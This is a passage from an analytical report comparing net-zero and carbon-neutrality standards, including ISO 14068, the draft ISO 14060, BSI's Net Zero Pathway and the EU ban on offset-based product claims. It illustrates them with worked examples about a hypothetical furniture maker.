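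The ideas became less binding when they moved into the ISO guidelines. Race to Zero's starting-line criteria are conditions of membership, and in 2022 the campaign was developing a mechanism to remove members who persistently failed them. In the ISO text, the same ideas became recommendations, each worded with "should", to organizations that had not signed anything. Nigel Topping, one of the two UN climate champions who led Race to Zero, nevertheless welcomed the guidelines as a "core reference text" that could bring others into alignment. Accepting weaker criteria in order to reach more organizations was reasonable if governments and scheme owners then copied the text into their own rules.

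It is hard to tell whether private schemes followed the guidelines, because the guidelines collected ideas already in circulation. A scheme that agrees with them today may have taken the idea from SBTi or Race to Zero, or had it first. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Under Version 2.0 of its standard, published in 2026, SBTi validates companies that have no net-zero target, and smaller ones that have no Scope 3 target. Both choices depart from ISO's recommendations, and ISO could not prevent them. Race to Zero also kept its own text, and Education Race to Zero's *Criteria checklist* (2025) still directs educational institutions to the campaign's 2022 criteria.

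### The UN report of the same week

Guterres' expert group released *Integrity Matters* at the same conference, three days before the guidelines' launch. The group's 17 members, chaired by Canada's former environment minister Catherine McKenna, spent seven months on it and consulted more than 500 organizations. Like the guidelines, it draws on Race to Zero and SBTi, so the two documents overlap heavily. Both cover the whole value chain, rule out using credits to meet interim targets, and recommend tying executives' pay to climate results. The table shows where the two documents and Race to Zero's minimum criteria differ most.

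| | Race to Zero, minimum criteria | ISO, guidelines | UN High-Level Expert Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net zero by 2050 | All greenhouse gases | All greenhouse gases | CO2 only; other gases "soon after" |
| First interim target | Within the next decade | Every two to five years | For 2025, then at least every five years |
| Fossil fuels | Phase out unabated use | Move away from use; no explicit ban on new supply | No new supply of coal, oil or gas |
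| Who checks | Partners check members; experts review partners | A competent third party | An independent third party |
| If a company fails | Removal from the campaign, once the mechanism exists | Nothing | Nothing, until regulators act |

Within one week, two documents meant to end the confusion differed on what must reach net zero by 2050. The difference is large for a dairy company, whose cattle emit methane. ISO set a single date for all gases, which it explains as a "common, understandable and ambitious target". The expert group followed the climate models, in which the subset of 1.5°C pathways that reach net zero for all gases do so around 2070 to 2075. The group reissued its report on 18 November because the first version was inconsistent about CO2.

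The UN report is much stricter on fossil fuels. Under its recommendations, an oil company that opens new fields cannot call itself net zero. ISO's guidelines recommend transitioning away from fossil fuels and using sector pathways that reduce coal, oil and gas, which would restrict such a company only indirectly. The difference may be partly due to how the two groups worked. The ISO workshops needed consensus among whoever had registered, while the UN group's members, chosen by Guterres, endorsed the "general thrust" of their report without having to agree on every recommendation.

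The expert group also had a clearer idea of how voluntary criteria become binding. In its tenth recommendation, it gives each kind of body a role. Voluntary standard-setters such as SBTi experiment and raise ambition, and campaigns such as Race to Zero turn the best practices into general norms. International standard-setters such as ISO then write broadly agreed ground rules for mass adoption, and governments regulate. The group called for regulation to start with large corporate emitters and for an international task force to coordinate it. In this scheme, ISO's role is to get rules widely adopted rather than to raise ambition, which fairly describes its guidelines except on methane and the cost of cuts.

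### BSI's Net Zero Pathway

A company can follow IWA 42 but cannot conform to it, because guidance contains no requirements. An auditor who finds that the furniture maker has ignored half the "shoulds" cannot fail the company, because the guidelines neither rank them nor set a minimum number to meet. BSI accepts this, describing IWA 42 as "not a standard on which to provide assurance", but offers to certify companies to its own Net Zero Pathway, a commercial scheme based on the guidelines.

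According to a BSI leaflet, the scheme runs in a three-year cycle. The company calculates its footprint under ISO 14064-1, and BSI verifies it. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredits BSI for the verification. BSI then uses a software tool to test whether the planned cuts would reach net zero by 2050, and audits the company's action plan against the "key principles" of IWA 42. If the company passes, it receives a certificate and a mark to display. BSI audits the company every year and verifies the whole footprint again after three years.

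There is a good case for the scheme. The guidelines recommend third-party checks of progress, and somebody has to carry them out. At the time, SBTi had no standard way to check whether companies were meeting the targets it had validated. Wood works for BSI, which sponsored his article *Your organisation has committed to achieve net zero*. He points out that a company can bring a target that another organization has already validated and have BSI review progress each year. For the furniture maker, a yearly review would be a real improvement over a target that nobody looked at again.

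BSI's leaflet rules out certification to IWA 42 "outside of the BSI Net Zero Pathway", which suggests that companies can get it within the Pathway. One BSI leaflet also says that auditors check progress against the guidelines, while BSI (2024) says they check it against the guidelines' key principles. Checking against the key principles is a much weaker commitment, and the seven-step leaflet does not list them.

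The test for residual emissions also changed. BSI's *Supporting your organization to progress towards a sustainable world* (2023) allows offset credits for emissions that it is not "financially or technologically viable" to reduce further. The word "financially" again allows the furniture maker's argument about expensive steel and foam, so the company could claim 300 residual tonnes instead of 80. BSI's description also omits the guidelines' requirement that the credits be for removals.

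According to BSI (2024), a client that passes the audit may display a "Net Zero Pathway Assured" mark, and one that has reached net zero may display a "Net Zero Assured" mark. Only the word "Pathway" distinguishes a company with an approved plan and 1,000 tonnes of emissions from one that has reached net zero, a difference IWA 42 was supposed to make plain.

The Pathway therefore probably improved the emissions data of the companies that bought it, but that benefit came mostly from ISO 14064-1, an existing standard with requirements. The Pathway also made the guidelines harder to understand and gave the organization that had hosted their drafting a product to sell based on them. A text with requirements would at least give auditors something definite to check. By mid-2024, BSI and its Colombian counterpart, ICONTEC, were convening the work to turn the guidelines into such a text, with a launch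 planned for November 2025 (Specification Online, *BSI convening international process designed to bring clarity and credibility*, 2024).

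## The ISO carbon neutrality standard (ISO 14068-1)

When BSI and ICONTEC began that work, ISO already had a climate standard with auditable requirements, though for carbon neutrality, a less demanding claim than net zero. That standard, ISO 14068-1, was published in November 2023. It replaced PAS 2060, a specification that BSI had issued in 2009 and revised in 2014, so in this case the criteria moved from a national standards body to ISO.

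Opinions differ on how much ISO 14068-1 changed from PAS 2060. Ian Byrne, a British energy consultant, convened the ISO group that wrote the standard and chairs the BSI committee that follows ISO's work in this field. In BSI's *ISO 14068-1:2023 Climate change management* (2024), a briefing for companies, he calls the requirements "very similar" to those of PAS 2060. The accreditation body UKAS lists more differences in *ISO 14068-1 migration from PAS 2060*, a bulletin for the auditors it oversees, but expects to need only about a day and a half for an initial review of each auditor's new procedures. By far the most important difference on its list is that ISO 14068-1 no longer lets a company base its first claim entirely on offsets, as PAS 2060 did.

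Companies had two years to switch from PAS 2060 to ISO 14068-1. BSI's *Climate change management* (2023), the British edition of the new standard, set 31 December 2025 as the withdrawal date for PAS 2060, and UKAS gave its auditors the same deadline. BSI stopped selling PAS 2060 verification on 1 January 2024, two months before its replacement scheme was ready. However, BSI (2024) told clients that they could use either document as proof of past claims. A company that had declared itself neutral in 2023 using credits alone could therefore keep citing PAS 2060 for that year.

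### From footprint to claim

The standard covers organizations and products, and "products" includes services, buildings and events. Senior management must first commit the company to reaching neutrality and staying there. The company then sets the boundary of its footprint. It must count all its direct emissions and those from the energy it buys, as Dixon (2025) explains to clients of the certifier NQA in *Reaping the benefits of your carbon neutrality update from PAS 2060*. For the rest of the value chain, it decides which emissions are significant, then either counts them or justifies leaving them out. A consumer product's footprint must cover its whole life, from raw materials to disposal. For a part sold to another manufacturer, the count may stop when the part leaves the factory, because the maker often cannot know how the buyer will use it.

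The word "significant" leaves some room for interpretation. Of the furniture maker's 1,000 tonnes, 700 are in Scope 3, and each category it can classify as insignificant reduces the number of credits it has to buy.

The company then needs a management plan. The plan has about 13 required elements, compared with five under PAS 2060, according to Auditel's *PAS 2060 vs ISO 14068-1* (2024), a white paper from a British consultancy. These elements include the resources for the plan and the people responsible for it. The company needs a short-term target, a long-term target and a date by which only residual emissions will remain. It should derive them from an accepted scientific method, such as SBTi's, or explain why it has not.

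The company must then follow a fixed order: cut emissions, increase removals within its own boundary, and offset only what is left. Absolute cuts are preferred, but cuts per unit of output are acceptable if the company explains how they will lead to absolute cuts. Outsourcing a high-emission activity doesn't count as a reduction unless total emissions fall. Emissions that customers avoid by using the product, such as washing powder that works at low temperatures, don't count either. It is less clear how renewable electricity certificates are treated. Auditel concludes that buying them will not count as a reduction, but also notes that the standard sets conditions under which a company may base its electricity figures on such contracts.

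Credits must represent cuts or removals that are real, additional, measurable, permanent and already complete. They cannot be more than five years old, and the company must retire them in a public registry within 12 months of the end of the reporting period. It must also justify buying credits instead of cutting more of its own emissions. Any type of credit is acceptable at first, including those for avoided emissions, but the company should shift towards removals over time.

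Finally, the company writes a carbon neutrality report and makes its claim, which must disclose whether the company still has emissions it could feasibly cut. Verifiers follow ISO 14064-3, ISO's standard for checking emissions statements. At NQA, verification takes at least three days of work and produces an opinion on the past period's data.

### How much stricter it is

| | PAS 2060 | ISO 14068-1 |
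|---|---|---|
| First claim | Offsets alone are enough, with a stated intention to cut | The company must show an actual reduction |
| Cuts made before the first period | Count, if the company has the data | Do not count |
| Minimum size of the cut | None | None |
| Removals within the boundary | Barely mentioned | Take priority over offsetting |
| Credit quality | General criteria and a list of accepted schemes | Detailed criteria for both credits and the programmes that issue them |
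| Reason for buying credits | Not required | Required |

PAS 2060's most lenient option was for new organizations. According to Designing Buildings' *PAS 2060 Specification for the demonstration of carbon neutrality*, an organization with no emissions history could declare itself carbon neutral in its first year by offsetting all its emissions, and had to show reductions only from the second year. ISO removed this option, so a new company must now establish a baseline and then cut its emissions before it can claim neutrality.

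The third row of the table shows a limit on what this achieves. ISO's *Climate change management* (2023), the catalogue page for the standard, describes it as a methodology that sets no specific emissions thresholds. A company that cuts its emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 999 and retires 999 credits can show a reduction. An auditor could object that its plan lacks ambition, but couldn't cite a figure in the standard. The new rule was worth making because it ends claims made without any emissions cuts, but it leaves the size of the cut to the company's plan.

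### A worked example

Suppose the furniture maker takes 2025 as its baseline, at 1,000 tonnes. During 2026 it replaces some of its vans and switches to a cleaner foam supplier, which brings the year's footprint down to 900 tonnes. It then retires 900 credits, for which it has until the end of 2027:

900 tonnes emitted − 900 credits retired = 0

The company may now claim that it was carbon neutral in 2026. It cannot extend the claim to 2025 or call itself net zero. Nor can it call its chairs carbon neutral, because each product needs its own footprint, plan and credits. To support the claim about 2026, it must document:

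- its emissions in both years, with reasons for any significant Scope 3 source it has left out;
- its plan, with the two targets and the date for reaching residual emissions;
- how it achieved the 100-tonne cut. If it had merely passed its deliveries to a haulier, the emissions would have moved from Scope 1 to Scope 3 and the total would have stayed the same;
- which credits it retired, and why it bought them instead of cutting further;
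- that its remaining emissions are not all residual. If 80 tonnes are, the company could still eliminate the other 820.

It is less clear what happens if the company emits 900 tonnes again in 2027. UKAS requires evidence of a reduction in every reporting cycle, which suggests that the company would lose its claim. Byrne writes that yearly reductions are not always possible, and that flat periods are acceptable if they fit the longer-term targets. ISO's *Climate change management* (2026), the final draft of the revised standard, is closer to Byrne's view, because it allows a company to measure a reduction against its baseline, and 900 is still below 1,000. On a straight line from 1,000 tonnes in 2025 to 80 in 2050, the company should be at 926 tonnes in 2027 and 890 in 2028, so it could emit 900 tonnes again in 2027 but not in 2028.

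The same ISO subcommittee is responsible for the draft of ISO 14060. According to a summary by Zevero (2026), a carbon accounting company, the draft prohibits companies from counting credits as progress towards emission cuts. The furniture maker has to cut 920 tonnes to get from 1,000 tonnes to 80, and it has cut 100, or 11% of the required cut. If credits counted too, it would appear to have passed its 2050 target while still emitting 900 tonnes a year.

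### The 2026 edition

ISO's members voted on the revised standard from 11 June to 6 August 2026, and it was published that September, according to *Is there a role for carbon neutrality in 2026?* (Jackson, 2026), a sponsored article by the climate policy director of Ecologi, a British company that sells carbon credits. The standard is now numbered ISO 14068 instead of ISO 14068-1, and its title no longer includes the words "Transition to net zero". The final draft lists no other changes and describes the revision as minor. Since ISO does not allow technical changes after that stage, the requirements should be the same as in the 2023 version.

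Jackson writes that the update more clearly places the standard within a net-zero strategy under ISO 14060, but the final draft gives little support for this. Its introduction describes carbon neutrality as a path along which a company needs fewer offsets over time, but it also rules out any requirements or recommendations on net zero, and the new title drops the phrase that connected the two. Removing it may even help readers, because a company with 900 tonnes of emissions and 900 credits could previously cite a standard with "net zero" in its name.

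### The EU ban on offset-based product claims

In the same month, an EU law made the standard unusable for much of its intended purpose. Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, applies from 27 September 2026. It makes it an unfair commercial practice in all circumstances to claim, on the basis of offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive impact in terms of greenhouse gas emissions.

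The quality of the credits makes no difference. If the furniture maker calculates a chair's footprint under the ISO rules, cuts it by half, offsets the rest with the best removal credits available and has an accredited auditor verify everything, it still cannot advertise the chair to German consumers as carbon neutral. Conformity with the standard is no defence, and the British edition warns users that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A product could still qualify under both sets of rules if cuts and removals in its own value chain brought its footprint to zero without credits, but few products are close to that.

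The ban covers claims about products, which in EU law include services. A company can still say that it was carbon neutral as an organization, subject to the general rules against misleading consumers, and the directive does not govern what it tells business customers. In practice, claims about a company are hard to separate from claims about its products. A shopper who sees "from a carbon-neutral company" on a chair's label will probably think it describes the chair, and a court might agree.

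In an article recommending the standard, BSI had already mentioned the EU's plans and conceded that the standard might "face limitations in the European Union post-2025". ISO nevertheless kept products in the scope of the 2026 edition. That makes sense for a body with members all over the world, but it means that a company can follow the standard exactly and still make a claim that is illegal in all 27 EU countries.

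### Whether to keep the claim at all

Supporters of a neutrality standard point out that net zero is a long way off. Jackson found that companies with net-zero targets on SBTi's dashboard had an average target year of 2047, with two-thirds aiming for 2050. They will all keep emitting until then, and a neutrality claim gives them a reason to pay for climate projects elsewhere while they cut their own emissions. Byrne adds that the credits can help finance projects in developing countries. According to Jackson, businesses say that customers recognize "carbon neutral" more clearly than any comparable claim, and SBTi's levels for ongoing emissions are unlikely to replace it soon.

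Without the standard, companies would still claim carbon neutrality, at least outside the EU. Before ISO published it, consultancies awarded logos based on their own definitions, and Auditel suspects that some of the resulting confusion was deliberate. Jackson describes private schemes designed to get clients to a claim as fast as possible, often run by the company that sold them the credits. Jackson's employer has an interest in the credit market, but the problem is real, and a public standard that requires emissions cuts and a plan is a clear improvement on such schemes.

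The main objection to the claim is to the word "neutral". ISO's final draft describes its definition as equivalent to what the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, calls greenhouse gas neutrality, in which removals balance all emissions. The two definitions cover the same gases, but ISO's standard also allows companies to balance emissions with credits for avoided emissions. If the furniture maker pays a landowner not to fell a forest, its own 900 tonnes still enter the atmosphere and nobody removes any carbon. Some critics would therefore restrict the claim to companies that buy only removals, an argument that Jackson acknowledges. SBTi's 2024 review also found that not all credits are reliable.

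Critics also doubt that the claim encourages companies to cut emissions. At a hypothetical price of $10 per credit, neutrality for 2026 costs the furniture maker $9,000, and its 100-tonne cut saved it $1,000, which is too little to justify replacing its vans. The requirement to show a reduction only partly makes up for this, since the company chooses how large the reduction is.

It can also be unclear which emissions a neutrality claim covers. Crown Oil's *Climate Change Management* describes the company as the first in the UK fuel sector to obtain carbon neutral certification under PAS 2060. The company planned to move to the ISO standard for its 2023/24 reporting. According to Byrne, the indirect emissions to consider under ISO 14068-1 include those from the use of sold products, which would be most of a fuel supplier's footprint. Customers who see only the word "neutral" cannot tell whether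 it covers the fuel they burn.

The standard is more useful to professional buyers than to consumers. Most of what it adds to PAS 2060 is in the plan and the report, where a purchasing manager can find out that 820 of the furniture maker's 900 tonnes are avoidable. Someone choosing a chair in a shop will not read either document, so the EU's ban protects them better than another disclosure rule would. The furniture maker could give both kinds of buyer the same facts by stating that it emitted 900 tonnes, 100 fewer than the year before, and paid for 900 tonnes of climate projects elsewhere. This statement would probably sell fewer chairs than "carbon neutral", because customers take the shorter phrase to mean more than it does.

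## The draft ISO net-zero standard (ISO 14060)

By the end of 2023, ISO had an auditable standard for carbon neutrality, but auditors could not enforce its net-zero guidelines. ISO aims to set auditable requirements for net zero with ISO 14060, which is still a draft. ISO's national members voted on the draft in the summer of 2026 and could propose changes, so any of the rules may differ in the published standard.

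### Two years of drafting and a vote

BSI and ICONTEC jointly lead the working group, which ISO (2026) describes as one of the largest in its history. Its hundreds of experts come from national bodies and liaison organizations. Over two years they held 15 international meetings totaling 41 days and wrote two working drafts and a committee draft. By ISO's count, its members submitted almost 5,000 comments on these texts. The group resolved them before agreeing to release the draft for a wider vote.

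The ballot ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026. Each national standards body set its own deadline for public comments, according to Oxford Net Zero's *ISO Net Zero Draft International Standard now available for public consultation* (2026).

The ballot result is not public. In late November 2026, BSI's *About ISO 14060* gave 2027 as the expected publication year and described the standard as "progressing towards final review". This suggests that the draft passed, or at least that BSI does not expect to start again, but it does not confirm the result. On the day the ballot closed, Trellis' *What's next for the ISO net-zero standard* (2026) reported that people familiar with the process did not expect a final vote before early 2027. If members ask for significant revisions, ISO must circulate an updated draft before that vote.

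BSI and ICONTEC had planned to launch the standard in November 2025, so it is more than a year late. Noelia Garcia Nebra, ISO's head of sustainability, said in Trellis' *ISO’s new net-zero standard is here* that the timeline was hard to predict because every comment needs an answer.

### Choosing a pathway

Once a company has an emissions inventory, it selects a published net-zero pathway, preferably one for its industry and region, and uses it to set its targets. The pathway largely determines the company's net-zero date, its emissions budget and how much it can expect to still emit at the end of the pathway.

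The draft therefore restricts which pathways qualify. An independent third party must have developed the pathway, and other experts must have reviewed it. Its assumptions and calculations must be free for anyone to read. It cannot rely on a new technology spreading at a pace that scientists consider highly doubtful. The emissions it allots to all sectors and countries must add up to a global budget that fits the Paris Agreement. *Net Zero by 2050*, a scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), is one pathway that qualifies.

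If several pathways qualify, the company picks one, not necessarily the strictest, and explains why it is appropriate. If no independent pathway exists for its industry, it may use one from its trade association if it can show that the pathway is independent and scientifically sound. Few trade associations will find it easy to meet that condition. The company can also use a global average instead.

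The company then sets a long-term target and interim targets, separately for each scope. The first interim target can be at most five years away, and later ones at most ten years apart.

A company must use a pathway that starts in 2020 or adjust a later one by subtracting the world's emissions since 2020 from the global budget behind it. Without this rule, companies could gain room to emit just by waiting for a newer pathway.

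### The Scope 1 budget

For Scope 1, a company must keep its cumulative emissions within a budget, as well as meeting its target for the final year. Suppose that two firms each emit at a rate of 100 kilotonnes (kt) a year at the start of 2025 and aim for 82 kt a year by the start of 2030. The steady firm cuts in a straight line, so its five-year total is:

5 × (100 + 82) ÷ 2 = 455 kt

The late firm stays at 100 kt a year until the start of 2029 and makes the whole cut in the last year:

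4 × 100 + (100 + 82) ÷ 2 = 491 kt

Both firms meet the 2030 target, but the late firm has emitted 36 kt more and would exceed a budget of 455 kt.

This example leaves out the rule that pathways start in 2020, and that rule makes the budget much tighter. A company can apply the rule using a "budget factor" from the draft's annexes, which is the number of years' worth of 2020 emissions that a sector may emit between 2020 and its net-zero year. In the IEA scenario, the factor for all sectors together is 14.4, with net zero in 2050. If each of the two firms emitted 100 kt in 2020, each has a budget of 1,440 kt for the 31 years from 2020 to 2050. If each also emitted 100 kt in each of the next four years, it has used 500 kt and has 940 kt left from 2025 onwards.

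After 2030, the steady firm would have 485 kt left. If its emissions kept falling in a straight line, they would have to reach zero before the end of 2041. The late firm would have 449 kt left and would have to reach zero about a year earlier. Neither firm could spread its remaining cuts evenly over the years to 2050.

The furniture maker has the same problem. Its plan to cut Scope 1 emissions from 200 tonnes in 2025 to 20 in 2050 adds up to 2,860 tonnes. The IEA factor for industry is 18.1, and if the company has emitted 200 tonnes a year since 2020, its remaining budget is:

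200 × 18.1 − 5 × 200 = 2,620 tonnes

The straight-line plan exceeds this by 240 tonnes. The company could comply by cutting faster, for example by reaching 12 tonnes in 2048 and staying there.

However, although the draft requires the 2020 start (a "shall"), it only recommends deducting the company's own emissions since then (a "should" in an annex on setting targets). A furniture maker that skipped the deduction could treat all 3,620 tonnes as available from 2025, and its straight-line plan would pass easily. A careful validator might object, but ISO could close this gap by making the deduction a requirement.

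**Budgets for growing companies.** The draft also allows other peer-reviewed ways to divide up the budget. In industries with a uniform product, a company can use the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach, which SBTi also uses, and multiply its permitted emissions per unit by its output. The draft's version adds a correction for market share:

target intensity = *S* + (*C* − *S*) × *P* × *M*

*S* is the sector's intensity in the net-zero year, and *C* is the company's intensity in the base year. *P* is the fraction of the sector's reduction still to come. *M* is the company's market share in the base year divided by its share in the target year.

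In an example from the draft, a power company emits 200 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2020. The sector as a whole should fall from 504 kg in 2020 to 158 in 2030 and 3 in 2050, so *P* is 0.309 in 2030. The company doubles its output by then while the sector grows by 39%, so *M* is 0.697:

3 + (200 − 3) × 0.309 × 0.697 ≈ 45 kg

Without the correction, the target would be 64 kg. The correction requires the company to cut its total emissions by more than half while it doubles its output, so a company that takes customers from its competitors can't push the sector over its budget. The draft also recommends that companies in countries with a 2050 date gain nothing from losing market share.

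### Where the global budget comes from

Company carbon budgets help the climate only if their sum is small enough. ISO starts with a global budget of 600 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) of CO2 from 2020 onward, which it equates with a 50% chance of keeping peak warming to about 1.6°C.

The figure is derived from the dates by which countries should reach net zero. The draft sorts countries into three groups and multiplies each group's 2020 emissions by a budget factor. The factor is larger for later dates because the same cuts are spread over a longer period.

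| Net-zero year of the countries | CO2 emissions in 2020 (Gt) | Budget factor | Budget from 2020 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 173 |
| 2060 | 14.8 | 18.7 | 277 |
| 2070 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 120 |
| Total | 32.0 | | 570 |

Deforestation and other changes in land use add about 20 Gt, which brings the total close to 600 Gt. At the 2020 rate of 32 Gt a year, the 570 Gt would last just under 18 years.

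If every country followed the IEA scenario to net zero in 2050, the same sectors would emit 460 Gt. The draft's approach to fairness between countries gives some of them later dates, which adds 110 Gt, or almost a quarter. This uses up much of the margin for staying below 1.5°C.

The draft's stated aim is to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, with little or no overshoot. A peak of 1.6°C fits that aim only if temperatures then fall, which would probably require the world to remove more CO2 than it emits. The draft encourages companies to remove more than they emit, but requires them only to balance emissions and removals. If everyone kept to the budget, there would still be a 50% chance of exceeding 1.6°C.

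### Electricity and the value chain

The budget is compulsory only for Scope 1, which accounts for 200 of the furniture maker's 1,000 tonnes. For the other scopes, companies set reduction targets for particular years.

**Scope 2.** A company must calculate its long-term target with the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid regardless of any contracts the company has signed. Its interim targets set the share of its energy that must be low-carbon, and it may meet them through contracts. The furniture maker, for instance, could promise to buy 30% of its electricity from low-carbon sources by 2030 and 70% by 2040. Nuclear power counts as low-carbon, as does any source that emits less than 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle.

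If the company signs a contract with a wind farm, it can meet its interim targets while its location-based emissions stay at 100 tonnes. It can eliminate those emissions only by using less electricity, generating its own or waiting for the grid to become cleaner. The draft leaves the company partly dependent on its government and power suppliers, but it prevents a company on a coal-fired grid from reaching zero through contracts alone.

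**Scope 3.** The long-term target must cover all Scope 3 emissions, but interim targets need to cover only "significant" ones. An emissions source is significant if it meets both main criteria, which are its size and the company's influence over it. A source that meets only one is significant if it also meets at least one secondary criterion: it exposes the company to risks or opportunities, sector guidance lists it, it comes from outsourced work, or employees cause it, for example by commuting.

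The furniture maker must set a target for emissions from its timber, steel and foam because they are a large source and the draft treats a company as having influence over its contractual suppliers. It also needs a target for its hauliers, even if they emit little, because they work under contract and their work is outsourced. Disposal of old furniture is harder to classify because the company has no relationship with people who throw out a chair years later. A target for disposal emissions is optional if they are small and depends on a secondary criterion if they are large.

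Under the draft, each company chooses its own threshold for "large", explains it and publishes the share of Scope 3 that its interim targets leave out. Two furniture makers with identical suppliers could therefore set targets for different parts of their value chains. A reader would have to check their reports to discover this, because their claims would not show it.

Companies must also set targets for energy efficiency and for moving away from fossil fuels, and must prevent deforestation in their own operations. For purchased goods that cause significant emissions, the draft recommends but does not require activity targets, such as increasing the share of suppliers that have net-zero targets.

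### The feasibility test for residual emissions

A company first uses its pathway to find its expected residual emissions, which depend heavily on its sector. In the IEA scenario, 2050 emissions are 1.5% of the 2020 level for power, 6% for industry and 34% for aviation. Using the industry figure, the furniture maker could plan for about 12 tonnes of residual Scope 1 emissions instead of the 20 in its current plan.

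A company that expects to exceed the level in its pathway must carry out a feasibility analysis and publish the outcome. It must explain why its situation differs from the pathway and why it considers further cuts infeasible. If the reason is technical, it must survey the solutions available at scale and compare their costs and benefits with the cost of durable removals. If the reason is economic, it must explain why it lacks the money, for example by showing that it is making a loss.

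The technical test includes a price comparison, which could change what counts as residual. Suppose low-carbon steel and foam would cut the furniture maker's emissions by 220 tonnes a year at $300 a tonne. If durable removals cost $500 a tonne, the company will struggle to justify keeping those emissions. If removals cost $150 a tonne, it can argue that emitting the 220 tonnes and removing them is cheaper. Progress in removal technology could thus weaken the case for cutting emissions. The same clause describes residual emissions as those that "literally cannot be eliminated", which is hard to reconcile with a price comparison.

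The test is still better than a definition alone. A company must publish its reasons and review its expected residual emissions with third parties at least every five years. An argument that was plausible in 2030, when low-carbon steel was scarce, may no longer hold in 2045.

### Credits and removals

Companies cannot count carbon credits as progress towards any emissions target. Every company must set aside some money for climate action beyond its own cuts and disclose the amount relative to its remaining emissions. It can spend this money on credits of any type. The draft sets no minimum amount, so a furniture maker that allocated $100 for its 1,000 tonnes of emissions and published a rationale could conform. Companies can also buy credits to address emissions from before their base year, or as one remedy for missing an interim target.

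Once a company reaches net zero, it must balance its residual emissions every year using only removal credits. No other organization may claim the same removals, and they must be additional, meaning they would not have happened without the project.

The storage must also be expected to last at least 100 years. If a method is likely to store carbon for less time, the company may make up the difference with a risk management mechanism, such as insurance or a buffer pool, which is a reserve of credits that replaces those lost to fire or disease. The furniture maker could therefore use a forest to balance the CO2 from its gas boiler. The 2022 guidelines had advised rule-writers to require permanent geological storage for CO2 from fossil fuels. That makes more sense, because much of this CO2 would otherwise stay in the atmosphere for more than a century.

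A company can't leave all work on removals until its net-zero year. Its milestones for removals must start within five years of setting its targets, and at each one it has to consider raising the share of more durable methods. The first milestone can be modest. One example in the draft is a feasibility study with pilot tests, which might not remove any CO2.

### Four claims and their time limits

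Under the earlier guidelines, companies could claim little about net zero until they had reached it. The draft defines four claims, each building on the one before.

| Claim | Short wording | What the company needs | Time limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspiration | "commits to set a net zero target" | A net-zero date and a promise to publish a plan | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2. Transition plan | "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan" | An inventory, targets and a published plan | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
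| 3. Progress | "on a net zero aligned pathway" | Interim targets and removal milestones met | 5 years, renewable | Up to 3 years |
| 4. Achievement | "achieved net zero" | Emissions at the residual level, balanced with removals | Shown again every year | Up to 3 years |

The aspiration claim is only for newcomers. A company that has ever announced a net-zero, carbon-neutral or similar target, which would include the furniture maker, must start with a transition plan. This rule prevents companies from replacing an old promise with a weaker one.

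The time limits are the most useful part of this system because they stop a company from relying indefinitely on stated intentions. If it has not published a plan when its aspiration claim expires, it must remove the claim from all its external communications. It must do the same with a transition plan claim if it departs from its pathway and does not disclose this within 30 months of making the claim. For a progress claim, the 30 months run from its previous interim target.

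The limits are still generous. In the draft's example, a company makes its first claim in 2027, publishes its plan in 2029, needs two extra years to meet its first interim target and makes a progress claim in 2036. It has then made claims under an ISO standard for nine years before meeting a target, and a company that used every extension could do so for 11 years.

The draft names no outside body that would order a company to withdraw a claim. Since a company can check its own claims, it might also be the only one to judge whether it must withdraw one.

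### When a company misses a target

A company that misses an interim target can stay within the standard if it meets three conditions. Its emissions in every scope must have fallen since the previous target date. It must have carried out its transition plan, or show that outside factors made parts of the plan impossible. And it must pay for climate action elsewhere to address its excess emissions. What happens next depends on the size of the miss:

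- If the company has exceeded only its interim Scope 1 budget, it must produce a plan for returning to it and show that it can still stay within its total budget.
- If it has missed a Scope 2 or 3 target by no more than 25% and can still keep within its total Scope 1 budget, it enters an adjustment period of up to three years. It keeps its claim but must state by how much it missed the target.
- If it has missed a Scope 2 or 3 target by more than 25%, or can no longer stay within its total Scope 1 budget, it loses its claim. It may then enter a remedial period of up to three years, with a binding plan and yearly verification, and regain the claim once it is back on its pathway.

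A company can use at most two of these remedial periods, and not for consecutive targets. If one fails, the company must stop referring to the standard altogether until it returns to its pathway.

The 25% threshold is much looser than it seems, because it applies to the target level of emissions, not to the promised cut. In the draft's example, a company plans to reduce its Scope 3 emissions from 150 megatonnes to 120 but only gets to 142. ISO calculates an overshoot of 18%, so the company keeps its progress claim even though it has cut only 8 of the promised 30 megatonnes, or 27%.

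The furniture maker could do even less. On a straight line from 700 tonnes in 2025 to 60 in 2050, its Scope 3 target for 2030 would be 572 tonnes. A 25% overshoot would allow 715 tonnes, more than it emitted at the start. If it cut its emissions by one tonne, to 699, and could attribute the rest of the shortfall to its suppliers, it would still qualify for an adjustment period. It would also have to address only the target year's excess of 127 tonnes, although the excess over the five years would be 383 tonnes if its emissions had stayed at 700 tonnes until 2029.

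The adjustment period at least requires the company to publish how far it missed its target, and it ends after three years. But for any target that cuts emissions by 20% or less, only the three conditions, not the 25% threshold, separate a company that made progress from one that made almost none. Measuring the miss as a percentage of the promised cut would fix this. For Scope 1, the total budget is a stronger check.

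### What changed from the 2022 guidelines

In turning the recommendations into requirements, the working group also altered much of their content.

| | 2022 guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Latest net-zero date | 2050 for every organization | The date in the chosen pathway, which can be 2060 or 2070 |
| Residual emissions | What remains after "all possible actions", generally no more than 5–10% of the baseline | What remains after technically and economically feasible actions, with no general ceiling |
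| Interim targets | Every two to five years | First within five years, then up to ten years apart |
| Just transition | A separate clause | A principle, with requirements in several clauses |

The draft lets a company align its net-zero date with that of the country where it operates. If the country has no date, the annexes assign one by income: 2050 for high-income countries, 2060 for upper-middle-income countries and 2070 for the rest. A later date also gives the company a larger emissions budget. A company that emitted 100 kt in 2020 would have a budget of 1,440 kt in a country with a 2050 date and 2,330 kt, or 62% more, in a country with a 2070 date.

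ISO justifies later net-zero dates for some countries on equity grounds, with good reason. Factories in poor countries have less access to capital and clean electricity, and few companies there would probably use a standard that required net zero by 2050 everywhere. But the draft assigns dates by where the emissions occur, regardless of who owns the factory, so a German carmaker's plant in a country with a 2070 date gets the same extra time as a local family firm.

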